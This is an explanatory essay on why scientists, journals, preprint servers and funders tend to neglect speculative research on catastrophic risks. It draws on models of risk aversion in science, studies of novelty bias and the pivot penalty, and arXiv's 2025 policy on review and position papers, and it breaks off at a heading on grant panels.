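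In the spring of 2012, Huw Price discussed setting up a research centre on threats to human survival with Martin Rees, the astrophysicist and former president of the Royal Society, and Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who had helped to build Skype. It became the Cambridge Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Price remarked that people thought some of the issues "a bit flakey". Rees agreed, and said that this was why the project was important, since serious risks might be neglected because they seemed disreputable. From then on, Price writes, the founders planned to use Cambridge's name, and those of their distinguished supporters, to make neglected subjects more respectable, and then to help work out which risks needed study and which could safely be left alone.

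The centre also studied the problem itself. In 2015 it won a grant from the Templeton World Charity Foundation for a project on extreme technological risk, and one of the project's five parts dealt with the culture of science. According to the application, the researchers would have to consider a wide range of possibilities at first, many of which would turn out to be of negligible concern. In 2017 the centre held a workshop at Trinity College with Douglas and several people whom the organisers called their mavericks, including speakers on the risks of nanotechnology and AI, on geoengineering and on cold fusion.

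Using a respected scientist's reputation to make a risk respectable relies on the same habit it is meant to correct. People who take a danger seriously because Rees does are judging it by who believes in it, as are people who dismiss it because a crank does. This is defensible if the reputation is used only to get a warning properly examined, which was the founders' stated plan. But a well-connected sponsor will find some risks more appealing than others, and a warning without such a sponsor is no more likely to be examined than before.

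People and institutions that lend their reputation to a disreputable subject can also damage their own standing. When Coyne attacked Price's article on cold fusion, he introduced him as academic director of the centre and asked what a Templeton charity was doing in such company. Price does not measure whether the centre changed scientists' opinion of the subjects it took up. It did give some researchers a place where studying improbable disasters was their job, so they did not have to justify the choice to colleagues. But their next employer might be a conventional department, where the hiring committee could see such work differently.

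## Why individual scientists choose safe projects

A scientist may have good reason to avoid a subject even when nobody looks down on it and referees judge it fairly. Peers give credit for results, and failed projects usually produce none. A scientist who needs credit to keep a job may therefore prefer a nearly certain modest result to an unlikely major one. Several researchers have modeled this choice mathematically, and others have measured what happens to scientists who change direction or get a secure post. Almost all of this work concerns risky projects or novelty in general, rather than speculative risk research specifically.

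### One scientist, two projects

In a hypothetical example, a scientist chooses between a safe project, which succeeds 90% of the time and gives a result worth 1, and a risky project, which succeeds 20% of the time and gives a result worth 6. Peers give credit equal to the value of the result, and nothing for a failure. On average, the safe project produces 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 and the risky one 0.2 × 6 = 1.2. If a thousand scientists all took risky projects, science would gain about a third more than if they all took safe ones, even though about 800 of the risky projects would fail.

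Suppose a safe project has a 90% chance of earning a scientist one unit of credit, and a risky project has a 20% chance of earning six. The risky project earns more credit on average, 1.2 units against 0.9, but the first unit may decide whether the scientist has a job next year, while the sixth brings a better office. Economists describe this with a utility function that rises more and more slowly, such as the square root. The scientist's expected utility is then 0.9 × √1 = 0.9 for the safe project and 0.2 × √6 ≈ 0.49 for the risky one, so the safe project is the better choice for the scientist.

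Peers could persuade the scientist to choose the risky project by offering a bigger reward for success, but the reward would have to be more than 20.25 units of credit, because 0.2 × √20.25 = 0.9. That is over three times what the result is worth, and far more than a community of scientists producing 1.2 units each could give. They could instead cut the reward for a safe success to less than 0.3 units. Everyone would then choose the risky project and be worse off than before.

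### Why peers do not pay for honest failure

*Rationalizing risk aversion in science* (2024), by the statistician Kevin Gross and the biologist Carl Bergstrom, explains why a scientific community finds it hard to give credit to scientists who try something difficult and fail. Gross and Bergstrom adapt a hidden-action model from economics, in which an employer can see what a worker produces but not how hard the worker tried. In their version the employer is the whole scientific community, which settles by custom how much prestige a paper in a given journal brings and how much a failed attempt brings. Close colleagues may know who works hard, but Gross and Bergstrom argue that they mostly follow the wider field's opinion when they hire and promote. People in the wider field see only a CV, which leaves out hours worked and risky projects that failed.

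Each scientist in the model carries out one study and chooses how much effort to put in and how much scientific risk to take. Scientific risk is the chance that the study yields nothing publishable even at full effort. Publishable results from riskier studies are worth more on average. Scientists don't mind scientific risk in itself, but they do mind risking their livelihoods. Effort is tiring, and each extra bit is more tiring than the last. The community can base credit only on results and cannot reward a better result less than a worse one. The total credit it can give is limited and depends on how much science its members produce.

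Gross and Bergstrom first consider what would happen if the scientific community could see both effort and risk. It would reward everyone who did the agreed work equally, whatever their results, because it would know that hard-working scientists without results had been unlucky. Nobody would fear failure, and the community would choose the level of risk that produces the most science for the effort. The same would happen if only risk were hidden, so the problem starts with hidden effort.

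When nobody can see how hard scientists work, one who has no results may have tried something risky or may have done very little. To motivate effort, the scientific community has to give more credit to those who publish than to those who don't, which discourages risk. It can offset this by offering very large rewards for major discoveries, but then scientists' livelihoods depend more on luck. Gross and Bergstrom conclude that scientists, who set their own norms for giving credit, will settle for more even rewards and safer science.

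In the invented example, suppose also that hard work lowers a scientist's utility by 0.3 units, that an idle scientist never gets a result, and that the credit given out must equal the value produced. On the risky project, hard work raises the chance of success from zero to 20%, so success must bring at least 0.3 ÷ 0.2 = 1.5 more units of utility than failure to make the effort worthwhile. On the safe project, hard work raises the chance to 90%, so a gap of 0.3 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.33, is enough. The best rewards that meet these conditions are as follows.

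| Arrangement | Value produced per scientist | Credit for failure | Credit for success | Scientist's utility, less effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky project, effort visible | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.80 |
| Risky project, effort hidden | 1.2 | 0.38 | 4.48 | 0.62 |
| Safe project, effort hidden | 0.9 | 0.41 | 0.95 | 0.64 |

In this example, scientists would choose the risky project if they could see one another's effort. When effort is hidden, they slightly prefer the safe project, although it produces a quarter less science. A planner who cared only about output would choose the risky project, which would leave the scientists a little less happy. If the burden of effort were below about 0.28, the scientists would choose the risky project even when effort is hidden.

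In Gross and Bergstrom's numerical example with a continuous range of projects, a planner can get 0.25 units of science from each researcher. The community's preferred customs yield about 0.203 units, or 19% less, partly because their gentler rewards also make researchers work less hard.

Their proof that risk-taking falls below the productive level covers only a special case, in which effort changes the chance of getting a publishable result but not its quality. For the more realistic case, in which effort affects both, they give a second numerical example and argue that the same logic should hold. They acknowledge that they could not prove this and that their mathematics doesn't rule out a case in which it fails.

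In Gross and Bergstrom's model, all scientists are alike and each does a single study. These simplifications matter in practice because real scientists can run a safe project alongside a risky one and, with some skill, can get a paper out of a failed experiment. A real career therefore gives better protection against failure than the model allows. The model also excludes very large projects, such as space missions, where teammates can see who is working. Gross and Bergstrom use it to explain why agencies that run programmes for high-risk research still ask applicants what they published with their last grant. The request discourages risk-taking, but an agency that can verify only outputs has few other ways to tell who worked.

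In the model, risk is the chance of having nothing to publish, so a study that applies ordinary modelling to a catastrophe counts as safe. Trying to establish whether a technology that does not yet exist could cause a disaster seems much riskier, because a researcher may spend two years on the question and reach no firm conclusion.

Speculative risk research may face a second difficulty that Gross and Bergstrom do not discuss. In their model, a good result is evidence of hard work. This is reasonable in most laboratory sciences, because few people get a striking and repeatable result by accident. But a careless scenario about an unprecedented disaster can look much like a careful one, and later events are unlikely to expose the difference. Colleagues who give such papers little credit may therefore be guarding against lazy work and feel none of the contempt that Price describes. If so, making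 the subject more respectable would not be enough. Researchers would also have to make their effort easier to see, for example by publishing models that others can run and calculations that others can check.

Gross and Bergstrom say that Registered Reports can protect researchers from bad luck, because a journal accepts a study on the strength of its design, before anyone knows the result. They expect this format to suit surveys, clinical trials and replications better than theoretical work. They also say that an author must persuade peers at the design stage, which is harder for someone whose beliefs differ from the mainstream. Both limits would affect much speculative risk research.

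### The cost of slow work

Scientists might choose safe projects even if they had no fear of failure. The philosopher Heesen, in *The credit incentive to be a maverick* (2019), considers a scientist who simply wants as much credit as possible over time. Remco Heesen uses "maverick" for someone who works on projects with a high risk of failure and a high reward, and he adds time to the usual comparison of the two. A scientist's expected credit per unit of time is

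C = p × c × λ,

where p is the chance that a project succeeds, c is its impact if it does, and λ is the number of such projects the scientist can finish in a unit of time. Raising any one of these usually means lowering another.

In the invented example, a scientist who doesn't mind risk prefers the risky project, because its expected credit is 1.2 against 0.9 for the safe one. That advantage disappears if the risky project takes more than a third longer. If it takes twice as long, it brings 0.6 in the time the safe project brings 0.9. A virologist who wants to write about a catastrophe that involves food supply or international politics has to learn some of another discipline first, and publishes less in the meantime. The virologist can therefore lose credit even if the subject is respectable.

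Heesen then proves that, if each further improvement in speed, impact or chance of success requires a larger sacrifice of the others, every scientist has exactly one best combination of the three. In his example, a scientist whose skills suit reliable work does best with a 52% chance of success and an impact of 0.38, while one whose skills suit ambitious work does best with a 38% chance and an impact of 0.52. They choose differently because of what they believe they are good at, not because one is braver. Heesen thinks such dispositions stay fairly stable through a career.

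This makes it hard to use credit to get the right number of mavericks. Heesen considers a planner who makes credit proportional to the square of a result's impact. The cautious scientist then aims for an impact of 0.53 and the ambitious one for 0.64, so both become more ambitious and the difference between them remains. If 30% of a community is suited to ambitious work and the ideal share is 60%, a general change in rewards cannot move the extra 30% without also moving everyone else. The natural mixture may not be good either.

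To reduce catastrophic risk, a funder would normally want a few well-placed specialists to move into the field, without making all of biology more adventurous. Heesen's result is less discouraging for that purpose than it first appears, because he separates the kind of project scientists do from the problem they work on. For the choice of problem, he reports a model by the philosopher Michael Strevens in which scientists spread themselves well across problems if each gets credit in proportion to the expected impact of their contribution. A reward for working on a neglected subject might therefore draw people in, but it would have to come from something other than ordinary credit, because a sound warning seldom earns much of it.

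Scientists also have a reason to leave risky work to others, because everyone benefits when somebody tries a risky approach. O'Connor cites this argument from the philosophers Erich Kummerfeld and Kevin Zollman. It should apply at least as strongly to checking warnings of disaster, because the whole world would benefit from a correct warning, while the burden would fall on the person who checked it.

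### Which laboratories produce the next generation

In his account of how science is narrowing, Stanford names fierce competition for academic jobs as one cause of caution. The invented example seems to support him, since an 80% chance of having nothing is too great a risk for a scientist when jobs are scarce. But O'Connor (2019) argues in *The Natural Selection of Conservative Science* that competition can also encourage risk-taking.

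O'Connor's computer simulation leaves out individual choice. It contains 100 laboratories, of which on average half start out doing conservative work and half risky work, and none ever switches. In each round, every laboratory attempts a project. A conservative project succeeds 80% of the time and brings 1 unit of credit. A successful risky project brings more, from 2 to 20 units in different runs, but the chance of success varies between laboratories, is always well below 80%, and is zero for between a quarter and half of the risky ones. After each round, the oldest laboratory in a random sample closes, and the laboratory with the most credit in another random sample produces a new one, as a successful professor's student might set up a group. The new laboratory does the same type of work as its parent. O'Connor ran each version 1,000 times, for 1,000 rounds each time.

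Larger rewards helped the risky laboratories, as expected, but the reward they needed to compete was surprisingly small. In one set of runs, risky and conservative laboratories took over equally often when a risky success was worth 10 units, even though the risky ones earned an average of only 0.5 units a round and the conservative ones 0.8. When a risky success was worth nearly 16 units, average earnings were equal and the risky laboratories took over every time.

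The explanation is that only the most successful laboratories start new ones. In another invented example, a safe laboratory succeeds 90% of the time for 1 unit of credit, and a risky one succeeds 20% of the time for 3 units. After ten projects, the safe laboratory has 9 units on average and at most 10. The risky laboratory has only 6 on average, but about 12% of risky laboratories succeed at least four times and finish with at least 12 units, ahead of every safe laboratory. If the two types are equally common and only the top 5% of laboratories place their students in good jobs, all the new professors will come from risky laboratories, even though more than half of risky laboratories finish with 6 units or fewer.

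In O'Connor's simulations, risk-takers took over more often when selection was stricter, with larger samples leaving fewer laboratories any chance of reproducing. She concludes that Stanford linked competition to conservatism too quickly. Both effects could occur in the same community, since competition may make individual scientists more cautious while also ensuring that the few whose risks succeeded train most of the next generation. O'Connor adds that her model leaves out one of the strongest pressures on young scientists, the need to publish their own work within a few years to get a job. That pressure rewards dependable results, and it probably matters more to someone choosing a thesis topic than how laboratories fare over several generations.

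The advantage of risk-takers also depends on whether success can be taught. An economist can teach a student to build models of household bargaining, but a student of Einstein may work just as boldly and discover nothing. O'Connor varied the chance that a student inherits the supervisor's rate of success. When the chance was high, successful risky laboratories gave rise to many more successful laboratories. When it was low, their students did no better than other risk-takers, and conservative laboratories usually took over at a reward of 7 units.

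If O'Connor's simulation result is right, bigger prizes for bold discoveries will do less than one might hope, because the winner's students cannot rely on winning too. She presents the simulations as an aid to reasoning and an account of how conservatism could arise, and she has not measured how well real scientists pass on their success.

Some research on catastrophes should be fairly easy to teach. A student who learns to track asteroids or model the spread of a disease can use the method for a whole career. Noticing a danger that everybody else has missed is harder to teach. A field built on repeatable methods could therefore renew itself through its students, while one that depends on original warnings might lose its standing when its founders retire. So the methodical part of catastrophe research is more likely to survive, whether or not it deals with the worst dangers.

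### What scientists earn for taking a chance

Empirical work on rewards broadly agrees with the worked example. *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies* (2013) used publications in biomedical chemistry to map which chemicals scientists had already linked to one another, then classed new work by whether it followed known links or proposed new ones. Papers that proposed new links were less common, and were more likely both to be ignored and to have a large impact. Their average reward was higher, but not by enough to make up for the extra risk. The researchers thought some scientists took the risk anyway in the hope of exceptional recognition. The study covers only published papers, so it omits projects that never led to one. Including them would make risky work look worse for the scientist who attempts it.

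These are novel projects within a single field, but a scientist who wants to study catastrophes often has to leave the field. *The Pivot Penalty in Research* (Hill, Yin and colleagues, 2025) measures the disadvantage of doing so. It compares the journals cited in a paper with those its author cited in earlier work. The size of the pivot ranges from almost none, when the mixture of journals is the same, to the largest possible, when the journals are entirely different. Hill and colleagues applied this measure to millions of papers and patents, then looked at how often a paper became a hit, meaning it was among the 5% most cited in its field and year.

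Hill and colleagues found that the further scientists moved from their earlier research, the less likely their papers were to become hits. The hit rate fell steadily from 7.4% for the smallest pivots to 2.2% for the largest. This penalty appeared in nearly every field, at every career stage and at different levels of productivity and funding, and it has grown over the past five decades. Work that moved further was also less likely to be published.

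Scientists may change direction because their old work was going badly, in which case the move itself would not be to blame for their poor results. Hill and colleagues tested this by studying outside events that led researchers to change topics, including the retraction of papers that other scientists had been building on and the COVID-19 pandemic. The penalty for changing direction appeared in both cases. The pandemic is the closer comparison to risk research, since thousands of scientists turned to an urgent threat at once. Papers on COVID-19 attracted many citations, but scientists whose earlier work was further from the topic did worse than those whose work was closer to it.

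The figures suggest that a scientist who makes the largest possible move into catastrophic-risk work would see the chance of a hit fall from about one in 14 papers to one in 45. Most moves would be smaller. Scientists whose own subject already includes the hazard should lose little. An atmospheric scientist who studies the soot from burning cities, for example, can go on citing much the same journals. A particle physicist who takes up engineered pathogens would face close to the full drop, and without a pandemic there is no surge of interest to make up for it.

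The figures describe citations, and a paper can be valuable without them. In The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), an independent evaluator praised the breadth of the data but thought the researchers had explored too little of what scientists gain by pivoting. The evaluator also raised the timing of rewards and changes in journals' preferences as other possible explanations, and questioned measuring distance by journals instead of fields. Timing seems especially relevant to research on catastrophes, because a paper on an unfamiliar danger may get its readers only when the danger starts to look real, and a scientist who needs a job in three years cannot wait for that.

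### Whether a secure job changes the choice

Tenure should remove much of the fear described in these models, since professors who cannot easily lose their jobs can survive some failures. Tripodi, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Tenure and Research Trajectories*, tested this on the careers of more than 12,000 American academics in 15 disciplines. They considered whether tenure selects productive people, leads people to work harder before they get it than afterwards, or frees them to attempt riskier work.

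Tripodi and colleagues found that academics published more each year until just before tenure. Afterwards, output stayed high in laboratory subjects such as biology and chemistry but fell substantially in subjects such as mathematics and sociology. After tenure, academics also produced more novel work and fewer highly cited papers. The researchers compared academics of the same career age who got tenure in different years, and compared people in jobs with and without tenure. The changes closely followed the year of tenure, so ageing alone does not explain them.

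These findings suggest that some academics hold back unusual ideas until their jobs are safe. The drop in highly cited papers fits the pivot penalty, but a simpler explanation is that people with tenure try less hard. The change in output counts somewhat against Heesen, who relied on earlier evidence that a scientist's productivity is roughly constant across a career. If job security changes what scientists attempt, their dispositions are less fixed than his argument assumes.

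Waiting for tenure, the obvious advice to a young scientist interested in catastrophic risk, may make the eventual change of field larger, because the scientist will spend those years building expertise in something else. Tenure also protects only the job, and a professor who changes fields still needs grants.

*Money, Time, and Grant Design* (2023) reports a survey that offered American professors imaginary grants with randomly chosen features and asked how each grant would change their research. Longer grants made professors more willing to take risks, but only if they already had tenure, which suggests that a longer grant is not a substitute for tenure. Even among tenured professors the effect was small, and professors were very reluctant to accept less money in exchange for a longer grant. Their behaviour with real grants could differ. But if the answers are accurate, a funder who offers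 five years of support for work on catastrophic risks will mostly persuade people whose jobs are already safe, because untenured researchers know that they will need papers to show the next committee when the grant ends.

*Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies* recommends giving people job security early, without tying it to productivity, and cites Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone company, as an example. The hidden-action model helps explain why such security is rare. An institution that protects people who produce nothing will protect some who are not trying, unless managers are close enough to the work to tell the difference. Managers in industrial laboratories often are, and managers at a small research centre devoted to catastrophic risk might be too. If so, the centre could keep employing people whose projects fail.

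### What scientists say they would do instead

In the models, credit and money hold scientists back from work they might otherwise do. Some scientists addressed this directly in a survey of recipients of Fast Grants, an emergency fund that the economist Tyler Cowen and the entrepreneur Patrick Collison helped start in 2020 to pay for COVID-19 research with very little paperwork. Marginal Revolution's *What we learned doing Fast Grants* (2021) reports that 78% of the recipients surveyed said they would change their research programme "a lot" if they could spend their existing funding without constraints, and 57% said they spent over a quarter of their working time on grant applications.

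The 78% figure is high, and it comes from scientists who were already successful. The question left the amount of money unchanged, so they were not just wishing for larger budgets. The result suggests that many scientists follow a research programme they do not think is the best use of their funds. But only 81 people answered, nearly all presumably in biomedicine, and they had all chosen to apply to an unconventional fund. Their answers were also hypothetical, so they may not match what these scientists would actually do.

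The answer "a lot" also doesn't show how respondents would have changed their research. Some might have attempted a riskier experiment on the same virus. Others might have dropped a fashionable topic they had taken up to please a panel, or gone back to a quieter line of work. None of the reported answers mention catastrophes. A scientist who privately worries about one can take some encouragement from the survey, because colleagues probably also have projects they are not pursuing. The survey is weaker evidence for a funder. Scientists freed from the constraints could leave their present programmes, but they would still have to find a neglected danger more interesting than everything else they had been putting off.

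## How journals, conferences and preprint servers treat unusual claims

A scientist who studies a neglected danger still has to publish the work. A paper might argue, for example, that a microbe engineered to digest waste plastic could escape, spread and eat through the insulation on electrical cables around the world. Nothing like this has ever happened. The paper would present laboratory measurements of how fast such microbes break down plastic, a model of how they might spread, and a rough estimate of the effects of a long power outage. It would span microbiology, engineering and economics, and nobody could test its main conclusion without causing the disaster.

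### The editor's desk

Editors at selective journals reject many submissions without sending them to referees, a step known as desk rejection. According to *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact*, editors use it to remove both the weakest papers and those outside the journal's scope. The editor of a microbiology journal might think the microbe paper is sound but reject it because its readers don't work on power cables, and an engineering editor could reject it because of the microbiology.

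Desk rejection can also turn away papers that later prove important. *Measuring the effectiveness of scientific gatekeeping* (Siler, Lee and Bero, 2014) followed 1,008 manuscripts submitted to three leading medical journals in 2003 and 2004. The journals accepted 62 and rejected 946, of which 757 later appeared elsewhere. The accepted papers collected more citations on average than the rejected ones. But the 14 most cited papers had all been rejected, 12 of them without being sent to a referee, according to Physics Today's *Journal rejection doesn't imply lack of article importance*.

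That result is less damning than it sounds. The three journals had accepted only 62 of the 819 papers that were eventually published, or about one in thirteen. Choosing those 62 at random would still have left about a one-in-three chance of missing all 14. The journals could tell good papers from poor ones but apparently could not spot the very best. Some of the rejections may also have been reasonable. Fiona Godlee, who edited the *British Medical Journal* at the time, pointed out that a journal for clinicians might decline an excellent biotechnology study because it was of little use to its readers.

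Other evidence is more favorable to editors. Jackson, Srinivasan and colleagues (2011), in *The Validity of Peer Review in a General Medicine Journal*, tracked 507 submissions to one journal and found that the papers it published had a relative citation rate of 1.6, compared with 1.1 for those published elsewhere. *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact* found that journals were better at identifying high-impact papers during initial editorial screening than after refereeing.

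None of these studies recorded whether the rejected papers made unusual claims, though Siler and his colleagues suspected that they often did. An editor who accepts one paper in sixteen has plenty of safe ones to choose from. *Peer review effectiveness* (2016), a summary of their work by the European Association of Science Editors, notes that policies that raise a journal's average quality may also make it more likely to reject unconventional or outstanding work.

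### What referees can check

If an editor does send the microbe paper out for review, two or three specialists will read it, each knowing only part of the subject. The microbiologist can check the degradation rates and the engineer can check the claims about insulation. Neither is an expert on whether the whole scenario deserves attention, but their recommendations will probably depend on that judgment.

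Referees have some difficulty verifying their judgments of any paper. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (Wang, Spinde and colleagues, 2026) sorts ten common criteria for judging papers by how well a referee can verify them at the time of the decision. Only one, whether the paper reports everything it should, was relatively reliable. Referees can partly check soundness and methods, but they have no reliable standard for novelty or importance. An ordinary paper can be accepted even if a referee finds it a little dull, because its data are sound. A paper about an unprecedented hazard has few data, so it depends much more on judgments of novelty and importance, which nobody can verify.

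Those judgments vary a great deal between referees. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, sent some of its submissions to two independent committees. *Publishing Without Journals* (2026) reports that about half the papers one committee accepted would have been rejected on a rerun. It also describes a 1982 study in which the psychologists Peters and Ceci resubmitted twelve published articles to the psychology journals that had printed them, after replacing the authors' prestigious institutions with invented, obscure ones. Three of the 38 editors and reviewers noticed the resubmissions. Nine articles went through review, and the journals rejected eight, mostly citing serious flaws in method.

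Twelve articles is a small sample, and without a comparison group that kept the real institutions, nobody can say how much the changed institutions contributed to the rejections and how much was due to inconsistent refereeing. But both explanations matter for the microbe paper. Its authors will be unknown in at least two of the three fields that judge them, so they will have little prestige there.

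Inconsistent refereeing can help authors who keep submitting. If each journal has a 10% chance of accepting a paper, and the decisions are independent, five attempts give a 41% chance of at least one acceptance. Persistence helps less with speculative work. Referees at different journals may all object that there are no data, in which case the decisions are not independent. Each attempt also takes time, and Information Matters' *Higher novelty longer handling process* (2022), an essay on a study of some 700,000 publications, reports that more novel papers take longer to get through journals. At six months each, five attempts would take up most of a three-year postdoctoral contract.

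*Demanding peer review is associated with higher impact in published science* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to separate the individual criticisms and replies in the review correspondence for 8,000 papers in *Nature Communications*, which publishes many of its referees' reports. Papers that had faced stronger criticism and heavier revision received more citations over the next three years. Criticism of a paper's novelty or contribution was among the least constructive and was the kind authors most often disputed. A hostile report is therefore poor evidence that referees are suppressing an idea, since they also give hostile reports to papers that later do well. But the journal had accepted every paper in the sample, so the study provides no evidence about papers rejected because of hostile reports.

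In *Examining the Cognitive Gap Between Authors and Peer Reviewers*, Yang and Zhang (2026) measured how strongly authors promoted their own contributions in 15,328 accepted papers from the same journal. Stronger promotion was associated with more favourable reviews when a paper was highly novel, and with more disagreement among referees when it was moderately novel. This makes it hard to choose a tone when writing about a catastrophe. A referee may read a sober statement that a billion people could lose electricity as salesmanship, but if the author softens it, the referee may not see why the paper matters.

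### Do journals penalise novelty?

Much of the worry about conservative journals comes from *Bias against Novelty in Science* (Wang, Veugelers and Stephan, 2017). They examined which journals were cited by 661,643 research articles published in 2001, across all disciplines. They counted a pair of cited journals as new if no earlier article since 1980 had cited the two together, and gave the pair more weight when the journals had little in common. About 89% of articles contained no new pair. They called an article highly novel if it was in the top 1% of its subject category for novelty.

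Over 15 years, highly novel articles had 57% higher odds of being among the 1% most cited in their category than articles with no new pairs. They were also riskier for their authors, with 15% higher odds of being among the 10% least cited rather than having middling citations. In the first three years after publication, they were less likely to be among the most cited. Even after 15 years, they had no significant advantage in their own field. Their success came from other fields, where their odds of being highly cited were 95% higher.

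Novel articles also appeared in journals with lower impact factors, a measure of how often other papers cite a journal's articles. The difference was about 17% after Wang and colleagues allowed for field, the number of authors and references, and international collaboration. Before those adjustments, novel articles appeared on average in journals with higher impact factors, so the finding depends on the adjustments, which are reasonable. Because the data cover only published articles, they cannot show whether higher-impact journals rejected the novel ones or never received them.

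In *Is novel research worth doing?*, Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues (2022) used publishers' own files on submissions, including rejected ones. The files covered 20,538 manuscripts sent to two biology journals, *Cell* and *Cell Reports*, and 6,785 sent to 47 physics journals. For each manuscript, the researchers took every pair of journals in its reference list and calculated how rare the pair was compared with what random citing would produce. The most unusual pairs determined the manuscript's novelty score, and the typical pair determined its conventionality score. A manuscript with a mostly standard reference list and a few odd additions could score highly on both.

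Journals accepted 32% of the papers in the sample. After controls, the acceptance rate for the most novel fifth was 5.9 percentage points higher than for the least novel fifth. Editors were responsible for most of this preference. They sent novel papers out for review more often, and in the final decision they favoured novel papers over others that referees liked equally. At *Cell* this final advantage was 18.1 points. Referees' recommendations had little to do with novelty, and referees disagreed no more about novel papers than about others.

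Conventionality helped far more, though. The most conventional fifth of papers were accepted 19.9 percentage points more often than the least conventional fifth, and *Cell* was the only journal with the opposite pattern. Wadley, in *Journal editors, reviewers don't show bias against novelty*, summarises the findings as a preference for novel work that is "well situated in the existing literature". Papers that cited an unusually wide range of journals also did somewhat worse in the pooled data, though nearly all of that difference came from *Cell Reports*.

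Teplitskiy and colleagues calculated novelty from the published version of each paper, so manuscripts that were never published had no score. About half of the papers that *Cell* rejected are missing, and so are most of the 44,350 submissions to the physics journals. They checked their results on 2,778 *Cell* papers for which they also had the original manuscript, and novelty was still associated with acceptance, but all of those papers were eventually published. If authors abandon their strangest papers after a rejection or two, the sample will make journals look more welcoming to unusual work than they are.

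The two studies may both be right. Suppose authors expect trouble with unusual papers and send them to journals a step below the ones the papers deserve. Those journals would accept them more often than their usual submissions. The papers would then appear in lower-ranked journals, as Wang and colleagues found, even though no journal discriminated against them. In that case, authors' caution would explain part of what critics attribute to gatekeepers. *The geography of novel and atypical research* (Ke, Pan and Mao, 2025) has since reproduced the link between unusual combinations of references and later impact in a database of nearly 38 million papers, but it did not test how journals treat such papers. The two *Nature Communications* studies do not settle that question either.

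### An unusual reference list and a speculative claim

Neither study measured whether a paper's claim was speculative. Wang and colleagues illustrate their measure with a 2001 paper showing that valproic acid, a drug for epilepsy and bipolar disorder, blocks an enzyme that helps to control which genes are active. Of the 861 pairs of journals in its references, nine were new, which put the paper in the top 1% for novelty in its field. It was also solid biochemistry, with experiments that any competent laboratory could repeat, so referees had good reason to like it.

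The microbe paper might score zero on the same measure. Fewer than 8% of the journal pairs that crossed disciplines in 2001 were new, so citing microbiologists alongside engineers would often not be enough to raise the score. A paper can also make an extraordinary claim while citing only one field, or draw a modest, well-supported conclusion while citing journals nobody has combined before.

Teplitskiy and colleagues offer an explanation for their findings based on another model by Gross and Bergstrom, in which scientists value research that changes their minds. A result can only change the mind of somebody who doubted it beforehand. Grant applicants must therefore persuade doubters before doing the work, while scientists submitting a finished paper can show doubters their results. On this account, unbiased reviewers would favour novelty in journals and mark it down in grant competitions.

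A paper on an unprecedented hazard reaches a journal much as a grant proposal reaches a funder, with an argument and a plausible mechanism but without the evidence that persuades doubters. If the model is right, journals should be less welcoming to novel work when the evidence behind it is thinner. This is an inference, since nobody has compared acceptance rates for speculative and well-evidenced warnings. It is consistent with *Nature*'s rejection of Enrico Fermi's paper on the weak interaction, one of the basic forces of physics, as "too removed from reality". Experiments could later vindicate Fermi's paper, but the microbe paper has no such prospect.

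The researchers could improve their chances by dividing the work. A microbiology journal would probably take the degradation rates, and an engineering journal the study of how insulation fails. Both papers would be conventional and would earn credit. But the warning depends on combining the two findings, so it would have to go into a third paper with no new data, or into a paragraph at the end of one of the others.

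### Preprint servers as gatekeepers

Authors who cannot get a paper into a journal can post it online themselves. Physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists mostly use arXiv, a free server for preprints, which are papers released before or without journal review. Moderators check whether a submission belongs there but do not referee it. Posting there seems the obvious way to avoid journal editors when a paper fits no established discipline.

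arXiv has sometimes refused papers too. Price describes the case of Rickard Lundin and Hans Lidgren, two senior Swedish physicists who in 2015 proposed a mechanism for the heat that Andrea Rossi claimed to get from his cold fusion device. By their account, the editors of *Plasma Physics and Controlled Fusion* declined to send the paper to referees, and arXiv would not post it. Price sees this as an example of the reputation trap. But the paper's best experimental support was Rossi's results, which did not stand up. A moderator who doubted those results was right, though their account cannot show whether the doubt came from the physics or from Rossi's name. arXiv does not ban the subject, since it hosts Price's own essay on the affair.

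On 31 October 2025, arXiv announced in *Attention Authors* (2025) that its computer science section would consider review articles (surveys of existing work) and position papers (arguments for a view) only after a journal or conference had accepted them through peer review. The Hong Kong University of Science and Technology's library reports that moderators had previously accepted such papers at their discretion. It quotes arXiv's explanation that generative AI had made papers without new research results fast and easy to write. According to The Decoder, authors must now supply proof of acceptance, and arXiv will probably reject papers without it.

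Computer scientists can still post new results on arXiv at once, without peer review, and 404 Media had to correct a story that suggested otherwise. But a warning about a danger that has not yet appeared often consists of an argument and a survey of related work, so it is likely to fall under arXiv's peer-review requirement even if a person wrote every word. Such a paper must now satisfy referees before it can appear on arXiv, where most computer scientists look for new work.

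Authors can post a paper elsewhere if arXiv no longer takes it. The Stanford Digital Repository, for example, has invited the university's researchers to deposit such papers, and gives each one a permanent identifier so that others can cite it. But few computer scientists browse a university repository for new ideas. Authors also lose early criticism, which is more serious. A weak warning on arXiv may get a reply within days from someone who knows the missing fact, while one under peer review is read by two or three referees, whose comments stay private.

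### Position papers at conferences

The International Conference on Machine Learning opened a separate track for position papers in 2024, and NeurIPS, another machine-learning conference, followed in 2025. Papers in these tracks compete with other arguments and do not need a new algorithm or experiment. Acceptance should also count as the proof of peer review that arXiv asks for, so the tracks matter more now than when they began.

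They remove one of the microbe paper's handicaps, the expectation of new data, but leave the others. Referees still have to decide whether a danger is important, which is the judgment they are least able to check. The reviews are likely to be as inconsistent as in the main conference, and a rejected author may have to wait months for another deadline. Wang, Spinde and their colleagues propose that a second person check whether a referee's criticism is well supported before it counts towards the decision. This would suit such papers, because a referee who dismissed a scenario as far-fetched would have to give reasons that somebody else found adequate.

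The tracks are also open only to subjects that machine-learning researchers regard as theirs, such as the dangers of AI, so a microbiologist worried about power cables cannot submit to them. Journals in other fields print essays and commentaries, but editors commission many of these, usually from people they already know of.

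## How grant panels score risky and novel proposals

The research behind the microbe paper would have needed a grant long before it produced anything to send to a journal, so a panel would have had to judge it from a proposal. Most of the evidence on how panels make such decisions comes from biomedicine, much of it from the NIH.

### From separate scores to one number

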